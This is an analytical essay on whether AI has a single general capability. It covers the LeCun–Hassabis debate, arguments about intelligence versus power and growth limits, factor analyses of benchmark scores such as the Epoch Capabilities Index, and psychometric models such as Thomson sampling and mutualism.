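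In December 2025 two prominent figures in AI argued in public over whether general intelligence exists, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and we only think of ourselves as general. He said humans are terrible at chess because they don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves. He also said that computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can. LeCun had made the point before in a Paris talk, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, in which he called AGI a misnomer and offered "advanced machine intelligence" instead.

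Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, but wrote that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses) to be approximate Turing machines in this sense. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

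Hassabis and LeCun are mostly talking past each other, and both can be right. Hassabis is describing what a learner could do with unlimited resources, while LeCun is describing what people manage with the resources they have. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, reply to Hassabis this way in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say that even if brains are, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

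LeCun's side also confuses the breadth of human ability with its height. Goldfeder and colleagues write that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, isn't objectively good at chess, since it is no longer particularly hard to create a program that plays far better. This shows a limit on how hard a chess problem people can solve, but it doesn't show how many kinds of problems they can solve. Echolocation, which they also mention, is a better example of limited breadth, because it is a kind of task that bats can do and people mostly can't.

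Hassabis's sense of "general" can't explain AI progress either. An old laptop approximates a Turing machine just as a new one does, so this property can hardly have increased between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The two men also disagreed less about what to expect from current systems than their tone suggested. According to Fortune (2026), both said at Davos the following month that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence.

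### Replacing intelligence as the target

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning an AI that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps in what people can do. They say a good definition must be achievable, consistent and measurable. In their view, the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues isn't consistent, because it calls human abilities general, and Legg and Hutter's isn't achievable, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment.

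One argument for tracking tasks and goals is that a system which divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is true if every task needs its own share. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, Beth draws her map once and uses it for every trip, so each new errand takes little extra energy. How much a system gains by specialising depends on how much its tasks have in common, and the argument relies on the unsupported assumption that they have little in common.

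Goldfeder and colleagues' target is also broader than the word "specialization" suggests. A system that could quickly learn any important task would be close to what Chollet means by intelligence. They would measure such a system by how fast it adapts to new tasks, but someone would still have to decide which tasks are important and how much each one counts.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would have evaluators give up the concept of intelligence and measure generality instead. They find three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that systems should do well at many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent ability, and that a real capacity called intelligence produces the scores. They keep only the assumption about many tasks, and define the generality of a model $M$ as

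$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the model's score on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ gives the probability that each task comes up. The result is the model's average score on tasks drawn from $Q$.

Suppose a model scores 0.9 at reviewing contracts and 0.5 at checking calculations. Its generality is 0.82 for a law firm whose work is 80% contracts and 20% calculations, and 0.58 for an engineering firm with the opposite mix. These scores still depend on weights, now called $Q$, but the weights are no longer arbitrary, because each firm can look up what its staff do. The best practical argument for the task-and-goal view is probably that a particular user with a particular goal can often say how much mathematics should count, while nobody can say how much it should count in intelligence as such.

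The approach also gives evaluators a reason to test many tasks. If they draw tasks at random from $Q$, an average over 100 tasks is about ten times as precise as a result from one. But benchmarks are rarely random samples of anyone's work, so their averages may be precise estimates of performance on the wrong mix of tasks.

Dhar and colleagues add a measure of spread, the same one that distinguished the broad system from the specialist earlier. A system that solves only the very easiest problems counts as highly general on that measure, so the measure can't replace the average.

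Critics of intelligence tests point out that a model with a higher score on Chollet's ARC puzzles doesn't always do better on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. This weakens the case for ARC as a measure of all-round ability, but it is less damaging to the idea of a general capacity, since voters may also be rewarding style.

Dhar and colleagues also offer a thought experiment about robots that must play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the three sports demand incompatible designs. Another just optimises average performance, and her robot learns a representation that transfers to all three. But that representation is very like the athletic intelligence her colleague was looking for. Their appeal to Occam's razor is stronger. Overlapping tasks and biases shared by learning methods could make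 scores correlate without any general capacity, so we may not need to suppose one. This argument succeeds only if those factors do account for the correlations.

Other critics object more to making AGI the goal than to how it is measured. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term gives a false impression of consensus. For instance, OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work, but they cite reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. They also describe a "generality debt", in which researchers who promise a system for everything can put off deciding what it should be good at, but the postponed work gets harder.

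They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them, and give users, other disciplines and affected communities more say in choosing them. They admit that they can't rule out the objection that the field only needs a better definition of AGI. But they think that people are usually attracted to AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word will feed hype however carefully researchers define it.

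This is advice about what to aim at, and it doesn't depend on what causes AI progress. Even if a single capacity caused every gain, a hospital would still need to know whether a model can read its scans.

### Power in tools and societies

In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, the writer Magnus Vinding disputes the claim that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. He distinguishes intelligence as cognitive abilities, which IQ tests partly measure, from intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. A person without arms or legs can have strong cognitive abilities but still be unable to escape from a lion. Humans built up the tools that keep lions away by using their hands, vocal cords and upright walk, as well as a brain that can absorb culture.

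Vinding sees the brain itself as a collection of tools, with no "special intelligence thing" among them. He compares intelligence to a country's GDP, a single number that predicts a great deal but depends on countless things. He says nobody expects GDP to explode when it reaches a certain level, and he sees no reason to expect this of intelligence.

Vinding is responding to a conversation between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, one of whom suggests that minds above a certain threshold can reap all the benefits of culture, and that chimpanzees' minds fall below it. Vinding answers that people differ greatly in how much they gain from culture, sometimes because of their looks or voices, and that progress involves many thresholds on many axes. His answer is a fair account of differences between people, but it does less to explain why nearly all people, and no chimpanzees, can learn to read.

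Vinding also contrasts two models of growth. In the first, human cognitive ability is by far the main driver of technological progress and its main bottleneck. Once machines surpass people in enough cognitive abilities, progress speeds up enormously, and the economy might double in months or weeks. In the second, which he finds more plausible, people are one part of a network that includes mines, power stations, scientific instruments and computers. Smarter machines remove only one of many bottlenecks, so growth continues roughly along existing trends.

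He supports the network model with history. Like Yudkowsky, he notes that human capabilities grew without bigger brains. He adds that computers have been far better than people at calculation since about 1950, yet the growth of the world economy slowed from above 5% a year in the 1960s to around 3% in the 2010s. But slower population growth explains part of that decline. Machines that can only calculate have also taken over just a small part of human thought, so their effect on growth is weak evidence about machines that could take over most of it.

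Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* borrows a more specific example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who wrote about the chip maker Intel in 2010. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips. Faster chips let those computers run more sophisticated simulations and do more of the design work, which helps the company produce the next generation of chips. Intel was thus already using its products to improve its products, but this did not lead to runaway growth. Naam observed that Intel's growth was slowing, as it had at most technology companies of a reasonable size.

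Suppose a new chip takes 100 weeks, of which 40 go on computation and 60 on human decisions, factory work and deliveries. Computers that are twice as fast would save 20 weeks, but even with infinitely fast computers the chip would still take 60. Vinding argues that AI faces the same kind of limit, because a million times as many agents writing better software would soon run short of hardware and energy. He therefore thinks that whether intelligence can explode is basically the question of whether the economy can.

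In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that people confuse the two. He recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains, and being asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts that his definition amounted to power, and that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent.

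Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Developers are making models better at valuable tasks such as coding, which Patel thinks isn't strongly connected to power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

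The Stalin example works better against the informal definition than against Legg and Hutter's formula. The formula tests every agent in the same environments, so Stalin would get no credit for starting with a state at his command. But real AI systems will start from different positions. A mediocre model that runs a company's accounts may have more influence than a brilliant one that nobody uses. This is a reason to track what people connect models to as well as what the models can do.

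The main reply to Vinding and Patel is that past bottlenecks need not limit a system that can also build tools. Intel's computers took over the computation and left people to do everything else. A system that could also make the decisions, design the factory equipment and direct the robots that build it would shorten the other 60 weeks. A commenter on Patel's essay similarly argues that machines have long been able to move things and have mainly lacked the intelligence to understand the world around them. Scientific understanding and political skill usually belong to different people, but an AI could combine them and run as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals.

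This would be unlike anything in Intel's history. But the reply assumes that AI will become competent at nearly all the remaining work, including the physical part, and the task-and-goal view disputes that breadth. If a system could speed up everything except the construction of power stations, the pace of that construction would soon limit further progress.

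## How far one factor accounts for benchmark scores

Language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate fairly strongly, whereas Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite weak correlations as evidence against a single scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, took 17 benchmarks and, for each pair, compared the rankings of the models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for two from different categories. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, about 62% within a category and 46% across categories. Subject matter makes a difference, but results on a coding test still help a good deal in predicting which models will do well in mathematics.

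Researchers use principal component analysis and factor analysis to estimate how much of a whole set of benchmark scores a single number could capture. Correlations between pairs of benchmarks don't show this.

### From a table of scores to one component

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, so that a hard benchmark on which models score between 2% and 10% counts as much as an easy one. Then they give each column a weight and add up each model's weighted scores. The first principal component is the weighted sum with the largest variance across models, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Without that limit, doubling all the weights would increase the variance.

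The component's share of the total variance indicates how well one number per model can replace the whole row of scores. Suppose there are $k$ benchmarks and every pair correlates at the same positive value $r$. No benchmark then deserves more weight than another, so each gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{k}$. The variance of the weighted sum consists of $k$ variances of 1 and $k(k-1)$ correlations of $r$, all divided by $k$:

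$$\frac{k + k(k-1)r}{k} = 1 + (k-1)r$$

The $k$ columns have a total variance of $k$, so the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.8, one factor accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5, or 84%, of the variance in their scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for 20%, no more than a single test does.

Real correlations are never all equal. When they differ, putting their average into the formula gives the minimum share of variance the first component can account for, because weighting the tests unequally may account for more. The share also depends on the number of tests. If every correlation is 0.5, the share is 75% for two tests and 55% for ten, so a study with fewer benchmarks can report a higher percentage even if its scores are no more strongly correlated.

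Principal component analysis summarizes all the variance in the scores, including variance from faulty questions and from skills that only one benchmark requires. Factor analysis in the strict sense first estimates how much of its variance each benchmark shares with the others, then looks for dimensions only in that shared variance. With either method, researchers need a rule for how many dimensions to keep. In parallel analysis, a common choice, they generate many tables of random numbers the same size as the table of scores, and keep a dimension only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding dimension does in 95% of the random tables.

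### Why studies find different numbers of factors

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, after removing near-duplicates from an initial 3,862. Scores on 12 tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests. Ilić and Gignac had expected four separate abilities under a general factor, but fitting that structure gave negative variances, which are impossible. They instead adopted a structure with one general factor, which accounts for about 66% of the variance, and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading.

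Ilić and Gignac called the general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement (learned expertise). Gignac had earlier argued that there may be more evidence for achievement, because a test of intelligence needs unfamiliar problems, and language models train on so much text that the problems may not be new to them. Chollet similarly objects that benchmarks measure skill rather than how efficiently a system learns.

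In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) concluded that language models' capabilities are "not monolithic". They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), reasoning (17%), and language modelling, or predicting text (31%). With so few models, the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly, but a second method that copes better with small samples produced similar groups of tasks.

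The two studies' results differ partly because they used different benchmarks. Four of Burnell and colleagues' tasks tested language modelling, and these make up most of the second factor. Ilić and Gignac used no such tasks, and nine of their twelve tests came from a single large exam, MMLU. Their three tests of specialised knowledge correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so including all three is almost like counting one test three times. They also had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and acknowledge that such a narrow set probably inflated the general factor.

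The choice of models also affects how well one factor accounts for the scores. Burnell and colleagues included both models that had only been pretrained and models that had then been trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning). Tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). One number can't describe a change that improves one ability and harms another, so mixing tuned and untuned models tends to produce a second dimension. That dimension might have been much weaker if every model had been through the same tuning.

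The methods also make the results look further apart than they are. After extracting three factors, Burnell and colleagues rotated them, which means choosing new axes that are easier to interpret. Rotation spreads the variance that all the tests share over several factors. The average correlation between their tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, the first principal component of the same scores would account for at least 58% of the variance. The same calculation gives at least 75% for Ilić and Gignac's table, for which they report a general factor that accounts for 66%. Both tables have a large common dimension, but it doesn't account for all the variance in either.

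Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared the possible structures using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. They tested how well each structure predicted answers they had held back, scoring it by the probability that it ranks a question a model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. A single general factor scored 0.90, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95. Six unrelated factors also scored 0.95, but were much worse at reproducing the correlations between questions. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark therefore describes these data best.

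### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Principal component analysis in its basic form needs a full table, but nobody has run every model on every benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their solution is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model. It assumes that

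$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on that benchmark.

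Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score σ(3 × −0.40), or 23%, and GPT-5 should score σ(3 × 0.65), or 88%. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 0, both would score above 99%, so their scores would barely differ. An index that combines easy and hard benchmarks can therefore track progress for longer than any one of them.

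A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test. For example, an old model and a new one can be linked through a middle model that shares one benchmark with each. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fix the difficulty of one old benchmark at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI's public scale instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, though researchers dispute whether a point represents the same amount of progress across the scale.

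The ECI can't show that capability has one dimension, because its equation gives each model only one number. Ho and colleagues say that one-dimensional capability is "of course not the case" and that they assumed it for simplicity. The equation's fit to actual scores is better evidence. It accounts for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The index's correlation with individual benchmarks in Epoch's correlation study ranges from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, but this is weaker evidence because those benchmarks are among the index's inputs.

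Some of the errors form a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. The researcher Greg Burnham finds a second dimension in patterns of this kind. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as one would expect of a generally stronger model.

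### Models from different years

All these figures depend on how much the models differ. In a group that contains toddlers and adults, taller people know more words, because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Among adults alone, the correlation nearly disappears. Epoch gives a similar warning about its own figures. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

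In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tried to take release dates into account. He collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For those 19, the first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance.

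He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only the differences from that line, which showed how much better or worse each model did than expected for its date. The trend accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. With the trend removed, the ten correlations between benchmarks were still all positive and averaged 0.71. The first component's share of the variance fell to 77%, which matches the formula's result for five tests with an average correlation of 0.71. Parallel analysis kept one dimension both before and after he removed the trend.

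Most of the common dimension therefore remains when models are compared only with the standard of their own time. This is evidence that the correlations do not arise only because newer models are better at everything. But Krakauer removed the trend that the single-capacity view is meant to explain, so the 77% describes differences between models from the same period, not the growth of capabilities.

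Krakauer also claims that the general factor has been weakening since early 2024. He divided the models by period into four groups and analysed each group separately, using the four benchmarks other than graduate-level science.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
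| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He explains the fall from 92% to 64% by a change in how companies build models. In 2023 they all improved their models in much the same way, with larger networks and more data, so the models differed mainly in how far they had been scaled up. Later, some companies built models that reason at length before answering, and others specialised in code or gave models tools. If this is right, the evidence for the task-and-goal view has grown stronger as the field has matured.

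The figures for the last period are too weak to support this. They come from four models, which is too few for parallel analysis, and Krakauer himself calls the second dimension in that period only suggestive. If the scores of four models on four benchmarks were unrelated random numbers, the first component would still account for more than half of the variance on average. A figure of 64% from four models is therefore compatible with either a strong general factor or no general factor.

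A narrower range of general ability among the models could also produce the whole fall without any specialisation. Suppose that each score is the sum of a model's general ability and an independent part specific to the test, and that the specific part always has a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 9, any two tests correlate at 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, and the first component of four tests accounts for 92% of the variance. If the variance of general ability falls to 1, the tests correlate at 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and the share falls to 62%. The share falls because the models differ less in general ability, although the tests depend on it exactly as before.

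Krakauer's data suggest that something like this happened. He also places models on a scale from 0 to 100 according to their first-component score on the five core benchmarks. Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4, both from the second period, are 58 points apart. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, from the last period, both score 100. As Krakauer notes, benchmarks also stop separating models when scores approach the maximum, and after that small differences between strong models may be mostly noise.

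Krakauer has a better comparison, which uses all five benchmarks and seven models each from the second and third periods. The share falls from 92% to 77%. He argues that release dates can't explain this, because there is hardly any trend within six months. The third period lasts six months, but the second lasts thirteen, which is long enough for a considerable trend. With only seven models in each period, one or two unusual ones could also account for the difference.

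When Krakauer pools the models and adds them to the analysis in order of release, the first component of the four benchmarks accounts for more than 90% of the variance at every step and ends at 93%. He argues that the many earlier models in the pool hide a recent decline. That is possible, because differences between old and new models dominate the pooled figure. The pooled analysis shows that one number still separates the generations well, but he had too few models to tell whether models of the same generation increasingly differ in their strengths.

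Krakauer also sees trade-offs beneath the general factor, in negative correlations that arithmetic alone would produce almost exactly. After he subtracts the first component, the ten correlations between benchmarks average −0.24, and seven are negative. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in that component, so subtracting it leaves roughly each score's distance from the model's own average. Those distances must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on some tests has to be below it on others. For five tests with equal variances, the average correlation is then −1/4, however the models work.

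The remaining correlations are positive between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53), but strongly negative between arithmetic and science (−0.80). This pattern suggests two groups of skills that models have in different proportions. It doesn't show that improving one group makes the other worse.

### The leaderboard in July 2026

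A larger and more recent set of scores does not show the collapse that Krakauer's last period suggests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses the 6 July 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs all models through the same tests. The main analysis covers 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Some entries are the same model set to reason for different lengths of time. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, including professional documents, command-line tasks and customer service at a bank. The others test academic knowledge, scientific coding, handling long texts and following instructions.

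Every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first principal component accounts for 79% of the variance, which is as much as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks contribute. In 95% of random tables of the same size, the first component accounts for less than 1.79 benchmarks' worth. The second component accounts for 0.91, well below the 1.57 needed to keep it, so parallel analysis keeps one dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also found a single factor, using scores from the same company.

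Even so, the number of factors depends on the rule for counting them. A different criterion, which accepts any extra factor that improves the fit enough, would keep four in the same data. Zhu also mentions a study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks that found eight factors under looser rules. There is therefore no single statistical answer to how many abilities language models have, though the first factor is much larger than the others under all these methods.

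Release dates account for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. Zhu extracted three factors and measured the first one's share of their combined variance, which was 74.5% before correcting for release date and 59.6% afterwards. These are shares of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, so they can't be compared with Krakauer's shares of the total variance. The drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33. Parallel analysis again kept one factor after the correction.

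Zhu chose release dates because companies rarely publish the size of their best models. For older, openly available models, size plays a similar part. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for the number of adjustable parameters. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. So size explains a good part of the agreement between tests, but the tests still agree after its effect is removed. A supporter of the single-capacity view could also accept Kearns's result and say that adding parameters is one way developers raise that capacity.

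Zhu also tested whether the benchmarks for paid work measure something that other benchmarks don't, as they might if professional tasks require abilities that exams miss. They don't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set before the analysis. They do group together if one forces a three-factor solution after correcting for release date, but those factors correlate with one another at up to 0.72.

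In a final test, Zhu hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A model's average on those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, a small improvement whose 95% interval excluded zero. The three factors did better with linear methods, which gave the best predictions, but worse than the average with methods based on decision trees. With linear methods, they also improved predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to paid work.

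The average therefore provides most of the predictive power, even for a benchmark left out of it. It predicts well partly because the models in the table have a range of release dates, and it would probably be less useful to a company choosing between rival models released in the same month. For that choice, Zhu recommends comparing models within one release window and reporting the benchmarks separately.

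## Whether the common factor is a cause or a summary

Epoch AI wrote in a post that the correlations between its benchmarks point to "a common factor driving AI capabilities". The correlations don't show that the factor drives anything. Kovacs and Conway (2016) point out in *Process Overlap Theory* that a general factor follows mathematically from the positive manifold, the pattern in which all the tests correlate positively with each other. Researchers can always extract a factor from such a pattern that correlates positively with every test. The factor's size measures how strongly the scores correlate, but doesn't explain why they do.

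Psychologists have argued for over a century about why test scores correlate, and some have found ways the scores could correlate without any general capacity.

### A hundred unrelated skills

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that overlapping causes can produce the pattern that Spearman had attributed to a general factor. In his later sampling model, the mind has a large pool of small elements he called bonds, which might be inherited traits, pieces of information or habits of thought. Each test draws on a random selection of these bonds.

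Suppose that AI systems differ in 100 elementary skills, such as carrying a digit or matching a pronoun to its noun. The skills are unrelated, so a system that is good at one is no more likely to be good at another. Each skill has a variance of 1 across systems, and a test score is the sum of 50 skills drawn at random. The variance of a score is then 50. Two tests share 25 skills on average, and their scores vary together only because of those 25, so the correlation between them is

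$$r = \frac{25}{\sqrt{50 \times 50}} = 0.5$$

Nearly all pairs of tests share between 20 and 30 skills, which gives correlations between 0.4 and 0.6. With ten tests, the first principal component accounts for about (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%, of the variance. A researcher would find a strong general factor even though none of the systems has a general capacity.

Tests can also differ in how many skills they need. If one test draws on a fraction $p_1$ of the pool and another on a fraction $p_2$, their expected correlation is $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$. For example, a test that needs 80% of the skills and one that needs 20% should correlate at about 0.4. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* notes that in a large pool, it makes little difference whether each test takes a fixed number of skills or includes each skill with a fixed probability.

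Benchmark scores correlate more strongly than the scores in this example. To reach the average correlation of 0.79 that Zhu found, every test would have to draw on about 79 of the 100 skills, and it would be odd to call skills narrow if coding and customer service both needed most of them. But the skills of real models are probably not independent. If companies add many skills each year, newer models will have more skills of every kind, and test scores will correlate even when the tests share few skills.

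Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that a skill able to help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson only replaced one g with many small ones. Spearman's theory gives the same correlations as Thomson's, because $\sqrt{p_1}$ and $\sqrt{p_2}$ behave exactly like the two tests' correlations with a general factor. *Measuring mental capacity* agrees that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, though they describe how the brain works very differently.

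I think Tredoux is right that test scores give us no reason to prefer Thomson's model, but the two theories have different consequences for AI progress. If scores on ten tests all depend on one capacity, a developer who improves it raises all ten. If they depend on 100 skills, improving one skill raises about five of the scores slightly, and the developer still has to work on the other 99 skills.

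In a language model, Thomson's bonds could be learned facts and small mechanisms that the model reuses across many tasks, such as one for copying a name from earlier in the text. This would fit Ilić and Gignac's suggestion that their general factor may reflect achievement.

### Abilities that help each other

In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues propose that abilities correlate because they help each other develop. They call this mutualism and compare it to the ecology of lakes. Lakes with clean water might also have more fish and more kinds of plants. A biologist could extract a general factor of lake quality from these measurements even if they correlated because the parts of a lake support one another. Similarly, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, and those strategies make memory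 more efficient.

They describe the growth of each ability by the equation

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of ability $i$, $a_i$ sets how fast it grows, $K_i$ is the ceiling it would reach alone, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps it. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

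so each ability ends up at its own ceiling plus some help from the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The ceilings averaged 3 and were uncorrelated, and every $M_{ij}$ was 0.05. A typical ability then settles at 12, because 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. The finished abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. Without the mutual help, the correlations disappeared. A second simulation used a common cause instead, with no mutual help but ceilings that correlated at 0.5, and produced almost the same pattern of scores.

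In the mutualism simulation, one person may do well overall because of a high ceiling for memory and another because of a high ceiling for language. No single quantity explains both people's scores. Yet improving one ability improves all the others. With the numbers above, raising one ceiling by 1 raises that ability by about 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by about 0.19, so about 71% of the total gain is in abilities whose ceilings didn't change.

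Something similar could happen while a language model trains. A network that gets better at French can learn more chemistry from French textbooks, and one that understands algebra can learn more from a physics paper. If so, its abilities should be less closely related early in training than later. Researchers could check this by training many small models on different mixtures of text and testing copies of each saved at several stages of training.

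Mutualism assumes no general capacity, but it predicts the same broad transfer as the single-capacity view. So if training in mathematics improved a model's law scores, that alone would not show that a general capacity had increased.

### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway attribute the positive manifold to executive processes, the mental processes that keep a person on task, such as remembering the goal, updating information and ignoring distractions. Most test questions require some of these, along with processes specific to a subject such as words or shapes. Kovacs and Conway call their account process overlap theory because tests overlap mainly in the executive processes they require.

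Unlike Thomson's skills, these processes can't make up for each other across domains. Suppose a person gets the executive part of a word problem right 50% of the time and the verbal part right 90% of the time. Their chance of solving the problem is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Perfect verbal skill would raise it only to 50%. Raising the executive part to 90% would bring it to 81%, and would also help with problems about shapes.

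Kovacs and Conway draw on experiments by the psychologist John Duncan in which people watched two streams of letters and digits and had to follow a sign showing which side to attend to. Some people could repeat the instruction afterwards but had not followed it. Almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a test of reasoning did this, and hardly anyone who scored above average did.

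The same sort of failure could make benchmark scores correlate. A model that fails to retain an instruction until step 40 of a task, such as which file to leave alone, will do badly at bookkeeping as well as programming. Fixing this would raise its scores on many kinds of long tasks but hardly at all on short factual questions.

Kovacs and Conway believe that there are several executive processes and that none of them can solve a problem without the relevant specific skills. They would therefore disagree with a defender of the single-capacity view who equated intelligence with staying on task. In their theory, the general factor summarizes the scores, much as socioeconomic status summarizes income and education. They also simulated scores from the theory without including a unitary ability, and a model with a general factor fitted those scores.

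The theory also predicts that the general factor will weaken as executive processes improve. Solving a puzzle with coloured shapes requires colour vision, but colour vision explains differences in scores only if some of the people tested have impaired colour vision. Likewise, once every model can stay on task, specific skills will explain more of the differences in scores. A weaker general factor in newer models would therefore not necessarily mean that companies had begun to specialise.

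### Burnham's two worlds

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two possible worlds that would explain why AI benchmark scores rise together. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the contingent world, models have many abilities that each take completely separate work to improve, and developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

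Burnham cites AlphaGo as an example of the contingent world, and the early success of language models against specialised programs as an example of the deep one.

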